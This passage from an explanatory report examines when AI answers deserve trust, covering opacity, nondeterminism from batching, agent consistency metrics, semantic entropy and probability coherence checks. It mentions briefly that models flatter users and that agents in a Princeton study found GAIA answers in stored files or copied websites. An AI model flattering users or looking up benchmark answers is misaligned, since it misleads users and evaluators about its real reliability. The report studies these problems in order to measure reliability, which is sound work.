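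Scientists also use instruments they don't understand. The necessary trust view allows this as long as someone trustworthy understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. But if a system is essentially opaque, so that no human could know all the relevant steps, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it. Koskinen describes a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that made image classifiers label a scene "toaster" whatever else was in it, for reasons that are not entirely clear. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but she might miss a subtler mistake, and no one could tell her when to expect it. Koskinen grants that tests of the kind Durán and Formanek recommend describe scientific practice well, but in her view they support reliance and still leave scientists with nobody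 to trust.

One objection is that developers can answer for a system without understanding every step of its computation. They choose the training data, decide which tests to run, and publish or conceal the failures. Similarly, a drug company can take responsibility for a medicine whose mechanism nobody understands, by running honest trials and reporting side effects. This answers much of Koskinen's concern, because developers can be honest and careful without fully understanding the mechanism. But it doesn't answer all of it, because training may set a diagnostic model's balance between missed cases of porphyria and false alarms without anyone having chosen that balance.

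A further objection is that science done entirely by people also leaves uncertainty. Researchers are not fully aware of their own assumptions, and peer review misses errors. Koskinen accepts that human minds are partly opaque, but replies that scientists don't offer these opaque processes as justification. A chemist may start from a hunch she can't explain, but she must produce evidence that others can examine. When an AI system's output is itself the evidence, others may have nothing else to examine.

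Her reply is less convincing if the system has a published record of careful tests, because others can examine that record. It also doesn't apply to some uses of AI, since Koskinen agrees that opacity is harmless when a system only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it separately. A doctor uses a model this way by ordering a urine test after reading its answer, instead of starting treatment on the strength of the answer alone.

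Accountability supports belief only indirectly. A doctor who could lose her licence over a false statement has a reason to check before she speaks, though she can still be wrong. A developer that faces penalties for false medical answers has a similar reason to test its model, but its staff can't review each answer before a user reads it.

### Speakers or instruments

It is unclear whether a model asserts anything that someone could be answerable for. Magnus argues that sincerity requires a speaker's words to match a belief, and that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) holds that a model inherits the products of human testimony, such as articles and reports, but not the standing of a person who testifies. It also discusses Ruyant's proposal that a chatbot's outputs are props in a game of make-believe. On that view, the sentence "this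 patient has porphyria" could be correct in the game but false about the patient.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) avoids the question of belief by judging outputs by the evidence available to the system. If a chatbot without access to tracking data writes that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the statement is unjustified whether or not the chatbot believes anything. The doctor can use this test too. If she left the patient's medication out of her description, the model's answer can't be based on it.

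*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) says that people treat chatbots as informants in everyday use, arguing with them and becoming frustrated when they evade a question. This habit doesn't show that chatbots are informants. Magnus prefers the sociologist Harry Collins's rule against treating an instrument as a participant in social knowledge without a very good methodological reason.

Treating a model as an instrument is safer for the doctor, because it makes her look for evidence that the model works on cases like hers. But it doesn't justify as much confidence as she has in a thermometer. A thermometer measures one quantity over a stated range, and its makers understand how it works, whereas a language model will answer questions on almost any subject and has no stated range.

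### What Google's researchers ask of AI systems

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, ask how a model would have to behave to deserve trust, whatever goes on inside it. They want developers to show through expert-supervised tests that it is competent in each field before deploying it widely. They also want the system to distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to keep its information up to date. An update about a new pope, for example, should also change what it states about the Church's views.

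They also ask for falsifiability, meaning that a system should give the evidence for its conclusion and say what would show the conclusion to be wrong. A system that diagnoses porphyria, for example, could say that a normal porphobilinogen level during an attack would rule the diagnosis out. Finally, a system should behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its views when the evidence changes.

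Marchal and colleagues think institutions must support a system's good behaviour. They propose secure digital credentials that identify a system's developer and version, public logs of significant updates, and procedures for correcting errors and obtaining redress. Credentials and logs would help with Magnus's complaint that companies alter chatbots between conversations. They would also show whom to hold responsible, though they wouldn't give that person the full understanding Koskinen requires.

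Much of this is a plan for future systems. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models still hallucinate and tend to be overconfident. They work for Google, which sells such models. Goldman would advise a novice to take that interest into account, although the proposals would mostly require developers to do more.

### Which cues carry over

Track records are the evidence on Goldman's list that applies best to AI systems, provided that they cover the right cases and the current version of the model. Credentials apply less well, because a person's credentials usually reflect more than an examination result. A medical licence is evidence of skills the examination did not test, since people who pass have usually also spent years treating patients. A model that passes the same examination has no such history, so its result is little evidence of ability beyond the kinds of question it answered.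 An appraisal by specialists who tried the model on difficult abdominal cases would give the doctor more information.

Of the interests that could bias a model's answers, the developer's matter most. A company benefits when users like its model's answers, and models sometimes flatter users or confirm what they already think. If the doctor mentioned in her question that she suspected porphyria, the model's agreement would be weaker evidence than if it had suggested the disease unprompted. Agreement among several models may also be weaker evidence than it seems, since they learn from much of the same text.

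Fluency, a confident tone and success on neighbouring topics are the cues most likely to mislead. So is skill in debate, because a model can argue against almost any objection, including a correct one. Its arguments are still useful when the reader can check them, even though the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. If a model diagnoses porphyria in a patient with abdominal pain and weakness in the arms, a doctor can look up whether porphyria causes both symptoms. If it does, that fact supports the diagnosis.

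## Getting the same answer again

A doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis can ask the same question again. Whether the second answer helps depends on what could have gone wrong with the first. Magnus thought asking again would tell her little, but scientists repeat one another's experiments, and she would soon stop trusting a colleague who gave a different diagnosis each time she asked.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and replicability

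*Artifact Review and Badging* defines the terms that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, applies to published research. Repeatability means researchers can reliably get their own result again. Reproducibility means an independent group can get the same result using the original group's materials, such as its programs and data. Replicability means an independent group can get the same result using materials it developed entirely on its own.

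The doctor tests repeatability when she asks the same model the same question under the same conditions. Suppose her hospital reports that the model diagnosed 95% of 1,000 patients correctly. Another hospital could test the reproducibility of that figure by running the same model on the same 1,000 case descriptions. It would have to use its own patients and write its own software to test the figure's replicability.

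Other bodies use the words differently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as getting consistent results from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. By that definition, the doctor's second question could also count as a test of reproducibility. In 2020, ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* swapped the society's definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication", so older computer science papers may use each word for what the other now means.

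This section uses "repeatability" and "reproducibility" as ACM currently defines them. Most claims about whether a language model gives the same answer again are about repeatability, even when researchers write "reproducible" or "consistent". Reproducibility matters mainly for published findings about models.

People also differ over what counts as the same result. Two replies can match word for word, give the same diagnosis in different words, or just both be right. A model can be repeatable by one of these standards but not another.

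### What repetition can rule out

Repeating work helps science correct itself, as the National Academies point out, but it corrects some errors better than others. When a laboratory measures porphobilinogen in one urine sample several times, each reading is the true level plus a random error, which changes between readings, and a systematic error, which doesn't. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so taking a hundred readings typically reduces it to a tenth. The systematic error stays the same size, so if the machine reads 20% too high, averaging won't correct that.

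A second laboratory with its own machine could reveal the fault, because it probably hasn't made the same mistake. Replication can therefore expose errors that repetition doesn't. But it won't expose an error caused by faulty chemicals if both laboratories bought the same ones.

The random choice of tokens is the main source of accidents in a language model's answers. If a model diagnoses porphyria in only 5% of its replies to a question, the doctor might happen to get one of those replies, but asking again would probably give her a different answer. An error that the model learned from its training text is systematic and can appear in every reply. If a model's replies never varied, the second would match the first whether or not the first was true, so the match would be no evidence of truth.

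### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A model at temperature zero always picks the most probable token, so it should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, but the services that companies run often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. If a computer kept three significant digits, 1230 + 23.4 would come out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because the computer rounds after each addition, the total can depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ is rounded to 10²⁰. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

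The programs that compute a language model's replies normally add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which of a graphics chip's many cores finishes first. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip and got results identical to the last bit. Some other programs do add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, but this common explanation for varying replies doesn't normally apply to language models.

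The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch and divides the work differently depending on the batch's size. Suppose each request requires a sum of 100 numbers. In a large batch, each core can add all 100 numbers for one request. In a small batch, most cores would be idle, so the program may split each sum into five groups of 20, give the groups to different cores, and then add the five subtotals. This changes the order of addition, which may change the last digits of the total.

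The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and therefore on the requests other people are sending at that moment. The server would give the same replies if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no single user can arrange that.

Usually a change in the last digits makes no difference, because one token is clearly the most probable. But if the reply to the doctor has reached "The most likely diagnosis is acute", and "intermittent" and "appendicitis" are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order. The rest of the reply then follows from whichever word is ranked higher, so the diagnosis she reads could depend on how many other people were using the service.

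Thinking Machines measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large, publicly downloadable model from Alibaba. They sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with the date of Feynman's birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

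The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. For example, a program splitting 1,000 numbers can always use groups of 256, with 232 in the last, instead of dividing them evenly among however many cores are free. When Thinking Machines ran Qwen3-235B with batch-invariant programs, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Batch-invariant software uses the chip less efficiently. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software produced 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens in 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. Thinking Machines had put little work into speed, so the slowdown could shrink. The results can still change if someone moves the model to a different chip or updates the software. Batch invariance also doesn't remove the much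 larger variation that comes from choosing tokens at random, which chatbots usually do.

The experiment shows that small, incidental differences in computation caused the replies to vary, but not that what the model wrote about Feynman was true. If the model had written that he was born in Boston, the batch-invariant version could have repeated the mistake 1,000 times.

### Two systems that are right 90% of the time

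Systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in repeatability. Suppose system A always solves the same 90% of a hospital's tasks and always fails the rest, while system B has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If both attempt every task eight times, A succeeds all eight times on 90% of tasks, compared with about 43% (0.9⁸) for B.

Researchers write pass^*k* for the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed, and pass@*k* for the share on which at least one does. At *k* = 8, B's pass@*k* is almost 100%, because B misses a task only if all eight attempts fail, while A's is 90%. A company that reported only pass@8 would make B look like the better system.

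A and B are equally good for a doctor who asks one question once and doesn't know where A fails. A becomes more useful once the hospital learns where it fails. If staff test A twice on the same 100 tasks, it fails the same ten both times, and they can look for what those ten have in common. They might find that all ten concern drug doses for children, and send such questions to a pharmacist. B would also fail about ten tasks in each round, but it would fail only about one task both times, and its failures would have no pattern to find.

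B is better when someone can easily check each answer, because it can retry after a failure and will need only about 1.1 attempts per task on average. Retrying never helps A. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish transient errors, which a retry can correct, from persistent errors, which reflect blind spots. They consider fixed failures far more manageable than random ones.

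When nobody checks the work, they are right if the failures follow a pattern that people can recognise in advance. Otherwise, A gets the same patients wrong every time. A system that always misses porphyria will miss it in the doctor's patient however often she asks, whereas B would probably find it on the next attempt.

### How consistent AI agents are

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, studied AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can take actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. They measured four properties that matter in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

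- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the instructions
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm this does.

They average the first three into a score they call "reliability" and report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. In this report, reliability instead means a tendency to give true answers. In their study, an agent that always fails can still get the highest score for consistency.

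Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and the study used 165 of them. τ-bench has simulated customers who ask for things like refunds and flight changes. The study used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The temperature was zero wherever users can set it. Users can't set it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so some of the variation in those models' results may come from random sampling.

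Rabanser and colleagues calculate outcome consistency from *p*, the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. The variance of the pass/fail results is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when half the runs succeed. They divide the variance by 0.25 and subtract the result from one, which gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or (2*p* − 1)². An agent's score is the average of this figure over all tasks.

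Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online results page, explains an error in the formula that an earlier version of the paper used. The formula divided the variance by the largest variance possible at the task's own success rate, but its estimate of the variance was too big by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1) for *K* runs. With five runs, every task with mixed results had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the formula replaced with zero. The measure had therefore become the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Four readers independently noticed the mistake.

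| Successes in five runs | Score under the earlier formula | Score under the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

Under the corrected formula, system A scores 1 and system B scores about 0.71 on average over five runs. The correction gives partial credit for near-agreement, but five failures still score as well as five successes. The formula uses only whether each run succeeded, so an agent that gave five different wrong answers to a question would count as perfectly consistent. According to the tracker, the measure shows whether the agent returns the same final response every time, but pass/fail results alone can't show that.

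On the Princeton tracker, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7% of attempts and scored 0.80. The most accurate succeeded on 80.0% and scored 0.85, but another that succeeded on 71.1% scored only 0.71. At most about 0.17 of the least accurate agent's score can have come from tasks it usually solved, so it was consistent mainly because it kept failing. Someone choosing between these agents would learn little from outcome consistency without also knowing their accuracy.

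*New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, earlier reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The tracker's figures are higher, but they use a corrected formula and include the newest models, so they don't show that agents have become more consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared how agents carried out the same task in different runs. One measure compares the mix of actions, and another compares their order by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. If an agent searches, opens a file and calculates in one run, but searches, calculates and opens the file in the next, the mix is identical but two of the three positions differ. Agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 for consistency in the mix and 0.58 to 0.78 for consistency in the order. The researchers also found that time, cost and other resources varied between runs, especially on GAIA. These differences matter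 to an auditor who must follow what an agent did or a manager who must budget for it, but they don't make an answer false.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

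It is less clear that reliability has improved slowly. The reliability score combines several scales, and a gain of 0.1 on it doesn't mean the same as a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that reliability may improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. Extending their early results in a straight line would give perfect reliability in three years, although they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. They also accept that inconsistency would stop mattering if agents became accurate enough, and they estimate that unsupervised, high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

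The tests themselves add some variation, because web pages can change between runs on GAIA and simulated customers on τ-bench may not reply the same way each time. The study also used only one agent program for each benchmark, and another program might have given different results.

An agent can be highly consistent for a bad reason. The Princeton researchers discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file stored with the task or on websites that had copied the benchmark, and they blocked these routes for the final version. An agent that looked up the answer every time would have been accurate and perfectly repeatable, but its results would not have shown how well it could answer questions whose answers it couldn't look up.

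### Repeated falsehoods and varied truths

Repeatability alone does not justify believing an answer. A stopped clock always shows the same time. A model that has learned a false date for the *Mona Lisa* may give that date in every reply, and the doctor's model may answer "appendicitis" every time because common illnesses appear more often in its training text.

Repeatability is not necessary either, at least when it means producing the same words. The 1,000 Feynman replies included 80 different texts, but where they first diverged, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. These answers are consistent and both true, because Queens is part of New York City. A useful test has to compare what replies mean, as semantic entropy does by grouping replies with the same meaning before measuring how much they vary.

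Users may even want varied answers. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming tools, which would be poor if they produced the same ideas every time. A doctor who asks for illnesses she may have overlooked could benefit from asking three times if porphyria appears only in the third list.

When answers to the same question contradict each other, at least some of them are wrong. Suppose the doctor asks five times, and the system answers porphyria three times and lead poisoning twice. If the patient has only one illness, at most three of those answers can be right. If all five answers had been porphyria, they could still all be wrong.

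Repeatability can also matter for reasons unrelated to truth. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves the same refund request only three times out of five. Even if the policy is unclear and neither decision is plainly wrong, customers in the same position can reasonably complain if chance decides who gets a refund.

### Withdrawn and updated models

Other researchers can reproduce published findings about a model only while they can run that model. Many of the most widely used models run only on their developers' servers, and a developer can withdraw or change one without notice. Someone checking an earlier study may then have the original questions and programs but not the model that produced the answers. In a presentation on reproducibility, Allison (2019) listed the obsolescence of digital materials as a cause of failed reproduction and warned that private code and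 data can make full reproduction impossible.

Researchers can still try to replicate the finding with a newer model, but a different result is hard to interpret. The National Academies say that some scientists see a failure to confirm a study as a possible first step towards a discovery, while others fear it is a sign of careless work. With a language model, the result may differ only because the company changed the system, and if the old version is gone, nobody can find out which explanation is right.

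The National Academies recommend that researchers share the output of any step that varies between runs and can't be reproduced even in principle. For a study of a chatbot, this means publishing every reply along with the questions, settings, dates and model version. Others can then check how the researchers scored the replies, but not whether the model would have given the same replies again.

The corrections to the Princeton study show the difference. Anyone with the record of passes and failures can recalculate outcome consistency under the new formula, even if a developer has withdrawn some of the models. But researchers have to rerun an agent to learn how it performs when it can't look up GAIA's answers, and they can't do that if its model has been withdrawn.

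Downloadable models such as Qwen3-235B avoid this difficulty, because researchers can keep a copy of the exact version they tested. If they also record the chip and software and use batch-invariant programs, another group with the same equipment should get the same replies word for word. Repeating a test on a model that stays on a company's servers would require the company to keep old versions available. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations test a system again whenever its developer updates it, because an update can change its consistency even if its accuracy stays the same.

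## Agreement across rewordings, samples and models

Asking the same model the same question again rules out little more than a chance answer. The doctor can learn more by changing something each time, such as the wording or the model. This is because, according to one idea in epistemology, a belief has better support if the method behind it would still have led to the truth in slightly different circumstances.

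### Sensitivity and safety

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. A driver who believes she has fuel because of a working gauge meets it, since the needle would point to "empty" if the tank were empty. If the needle is stuck at "full", she doesn't meet it, even when the tank is full.

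Ernest Sosa objected in 1999 that sensitivity excludes too much. Someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her apartment block and believes it will soon be in the basement. If the bag had snagged on the way, she would still believe this, so her belief is not sensitive. But bags almost never snag, and she seems to know where hers is going. Sosa and Timothy Williamson therefore favour a different condition called safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. Her belief about the bag is safe, but Henry's belief about the barn isn't, because he could easily have been looking at a façade.

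The answer "porphyria" is sensitive only if the model wouldn't have given it had the patient not had porphyria. But without porphyria she would probably have had another illness with the same symptoms, such as lead poisoning. The doctor would then have typed the same description and received the same answer. An answer based only on that description can't be sensitive to the difference between the two illnesses. The urine test can distinguish them because lead poisoning doesn't normally raise porphobilinogen much.

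Safety would require that the doctor could not easily have got a false answer by asking as she did. She might have listed the symptoms in another order, or the program might have sampled different tokens. If the model would often have wrongly answered "appendicitis" in those cases, she was lucky to get the right diagnosis.

She can test part of this by rewording the question, but a safe belief must also be true, and a model can answer "appendicitis" to every version and still be wrong. Like fluency, stability supports an answer only if it is more common among right answers than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones stay the same across five rewordings. An answer that stays the same then has a 90% chance of being right.

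### Rewording the question

Current models still change their answers when someone rewords a question. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 350 families of logic questions, each containing equivalent versions of one problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no significant difference. GPT-5.4 did worst on families with nested negation, such as "it is not true that the patient does not have porphyria", and was consistent on only half of them.

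A model can be accurate on single questions and still do badly on a test of consistency across rewordings, because one wrong answer to any version makes its answers inconsistent. A doctor who asks once won't notice, but hospital staff who each describe similar patients in their own words may see contradictory answers.

### Semantic entropy

Comparing free-text answers is harder than comparing answers to logic questions, because two replies can use different words and mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that compares meanings to detect confabulations, their term for false answers that vary arbitrarily with chance factors such as the random choice of tokens. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right protein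 variant and sometimes a wrong one.

The method has three steps. The program first samples several answers to the question, usually ten. A language model then sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other. As replies to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to the same group. Finally, the program calculates the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

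*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, and the natural logarithm gives the entropy in units called nats. Suppose seven of the doctor's ten answers are porphyria, two are lead poisoning and one is appendicitis. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

This version only counts answers, so anyone who can question a model can use it. The main version also weights answers by their token probabilities, but the two performed about equally well.

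Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For ordinary entropy, which counts each phrasing as a separate answer, the figure was 69%. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are now several generations old.

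Grouping replies can go wrong. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model gave the exact date in two replies and only the year, 1998, in a third. The program put the year in a separate group, so it flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

A more serious limit is that the method, like repetition in general, can't detect an error that a model makes every time, because ten identical false answers have an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. Low semantic entropy shows only that the answers agree, so *HalluScan* (2026), a set of tests for hallucination detectors, goes too far in describing it as a sign of "factual grounding".

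Later work has found practical problems too. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still ranks semantic entropy among the best detectors, but describes it as needing a lot of computation and offers a way to estimate it with less. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested semantic entropy on long replies from four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, in which one false claim often followed another. The later false claims in a run outnumbered the first ones by almost four to one, and their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower.

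Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model's uncertainty rises when it first writes something false, then quickly falls because the false claim is now part of the text it continues. For example, once a reply has named an article that doesn't exist, the model may supply the journal and volume with little uncertainty. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The comparison covers only false claims, so it suggests that later errors are harder to detect but doesn't show what share of them a detector would miss.

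### Majority voting

A program can also sample several answers and return the most common one, which researchers call majority voting or self-consistency. This helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right on a yes/no question, the majority of five is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

If each sample has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation shows that the majority of five is right just 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes the user more likely to get the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is true. With the 7–2–1 split, the doctor would get the answer "porphyria" and might never learn that three of the ten answers were different.

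### Coherence without an answer key

The doctor can also check a model's answers against the laws of probability. The probability that the patient has porphyria and the probability that she doesn't must add up to one. If a model gives 0.7 for the first and, in a separate session, 0.5 for the second, they can't both be right, and the doctor can see this without waiting for the lab results.

This makes coherence useful where nobody will know the answer for years. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) pairs a question about whether anyone frozen for more than a year will be revived or emulated before 2200 with its negation. We can check today whether the two probabilities sum to 1.

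Researchers often measure incoherence by treating probabilities as prices. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.5, a bettor could sell one ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the patient has porphyria, and another for $0.50 that pays $1 if she doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor collects $1.20, pays out $1 and gains 20 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

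Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied ten consistency checks to models that predict news events (*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, 2024). The negation check tests whether the probabilities a model gives for a claim and its negation add up to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini failed it on 58% of the pairs in one set of questions and 52% in another. The researchers counted a pair as a failure if its probabilities were at least as incoherent as 0.5 for the claim and 0.6 for its negation.

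In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 newer models on stock prices. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events on the next trading day. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38 to two neighbouring ranges of returns but 0.82 to the combined range, although the two probabilities add up to 0.78.

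Their measure is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. It also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. It averaged 0.002 (about 0.2 percentage points) for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 (about 20 percentage points) for Mistral Small 3.2.

Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant notes to GPT-OSS-120B's instructions. Incoherence rose significantly when the person asking mentioned drinking coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. It rose most when the person expressed optimism or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Some notes raised it about tenfold. A note about coffee shouldn't affect a forecast, so this is also a failure of robustness.

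GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability in all five runs for 95% of the questions, so its incoherence was mostly not random. Averaging repeated answers reduced it only slightly. The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once, but people who ask related questions on different days don't get that benefit.

### Whether coherent forecasts are better forecasts

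Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Paleka and colleagues note that a model could pass several of their checks, including negation, by answering 50% to everything.

In practice, more coherent models tend to forecast better. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked their models by coherence and by Brier score (the average squared difference between probability and outcome), the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found a similarly strong link for one check on conditional probabilities. For negation, however, the correlation between incoherence and a worse Brier score was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. Better models may simply be better at both coherence and forecasting, in which case making a given model more coherent would not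 necessarily make it more accurate.

Experiments that try this have had mixed results. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove incoherence and found no reliable gain in accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, in which a small Qwen3 model was trained to forecast and then tested for coherence. Overall incoherence fell by 15%, but incoherence on negation rose by 46%.

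Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, help explain why adjusting the probabilities alone does little. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news, and generated related questions for each one. Moving the probabilities to a nearby coherent set removed all the incoherence but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. They then trained a second model to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. This removed more than 80% of the incoherence and improved the score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% without the reasoning.

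Suppose the doctor's model gives a probability of 0.7 for porphyria and 0.5 against. The second answer implies 0.5 for porphyria, and averaging that with 0.7 gives a coherent 0.6 for and 0.4 against. But the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which answer was further from the truth. The written reasoning might show that one answer overlooked the normal scan. An incoherent pair is therefore a good reason to look at the evidence again, but it is a poor guide to what the probability should be.

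### The reliance certificate

Many questions put to language models have no agreed answer and no natural probability. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a test for such questions when the choice is between two options. They draw on the epistemological concept of safety and on Keith DeRose's view that a belief is better supported the more the situation could differ from the actual one with the belief still matching the truth. They define warrant as the range of circumstances over which a recommendation has support, and estimate it with a "reliance certificate".

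The certificate has four tiers of tests. The table applies them to one of the paper's examples, whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students.

| Tier | Change to the question | Example | Grade if the choice first changes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the model answers it again | The same question ten more times | No Warrant |
| 1 | New wording, same decision | The options in reverse order, or "which is worse?" | No Warrant |
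| 2 | A narrower case | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | A broader or related case | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

A recommendation that never changes gets the highest grade, Strong Warrant. The grades also help users see what to find out next. For example, if the model switches to recommending the tablet when the students study art, a buyer needs to know what her students study before she relies on the answer.

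Vardi and Sedoc used two sets of questions, one of which had 100 questions on 22 everyday and professional topics and was put to seven models. A language model wrote most of the variations, and 18 people judged a sample of 24. For 23 of these, most of the judges agreed that the variation was of the intended kind.

The grades depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got the grade No Warrant on 81 of the 100 questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol got it on 25. The grades also differed from the models' stated confidence. Two models reported 100% confidence that one of two concert bookings was better for an artist, but changed their choice when asked again.

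The other set had 40 questions, ten for each grade. Experts in the relevant fields had written the questions or checked their intended grades in advance. All six models gave higher average grades to questions meant to have more warrant, and the trend was statistically significant for five of them. The models' grades matched the intended grades on between 30% and 60% of the questions, compared with 25% expected by chance.

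### Whether consensus can validate warrant

Warrant can't be observed directly, so Vardi and Sedoc used human agreement as an indirect sign of it. They reasoned that people should agree more about a recommendation that holds in many circumstances, because it matters less which circumstances each person has in mind. About 21 people answered each of the 100 questions without seeing the models' choices. Higher grades went with more human agreement for all seven models. The correlation was significant for six of them, ranging from 0.37 to 0.59. The link remained after they allowed for how long people took to answer, a rough measure of difficulty.

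This is evidence that the certificate measures something people also respond to, but that something might not be truth. If most people share a mistaken opinion, the training text probably contains it many times, and a model may repeat it under every rewording. Human consensus would then coincide with a high grade because both came from the same mistake.

People can also disagree about a question that has a clear answer. They split roughly 14 to 8 when asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. Five of the seven models still received Basic Warrant. The low consensus here probably reflects the people surveyed more than the quality of the recommendation.

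The experts' questions provide better evidence. The experts had also named the better option for 30 of these questions, and a model's choice matched theirs whenever the model's grade was above No Warrant. A larger test could use questions with known answers and count how often the answers in each grade are right. Some of the 100 questions could already be used this way, such as whether motorcycles or trains are safer, which accident statistics can settle.

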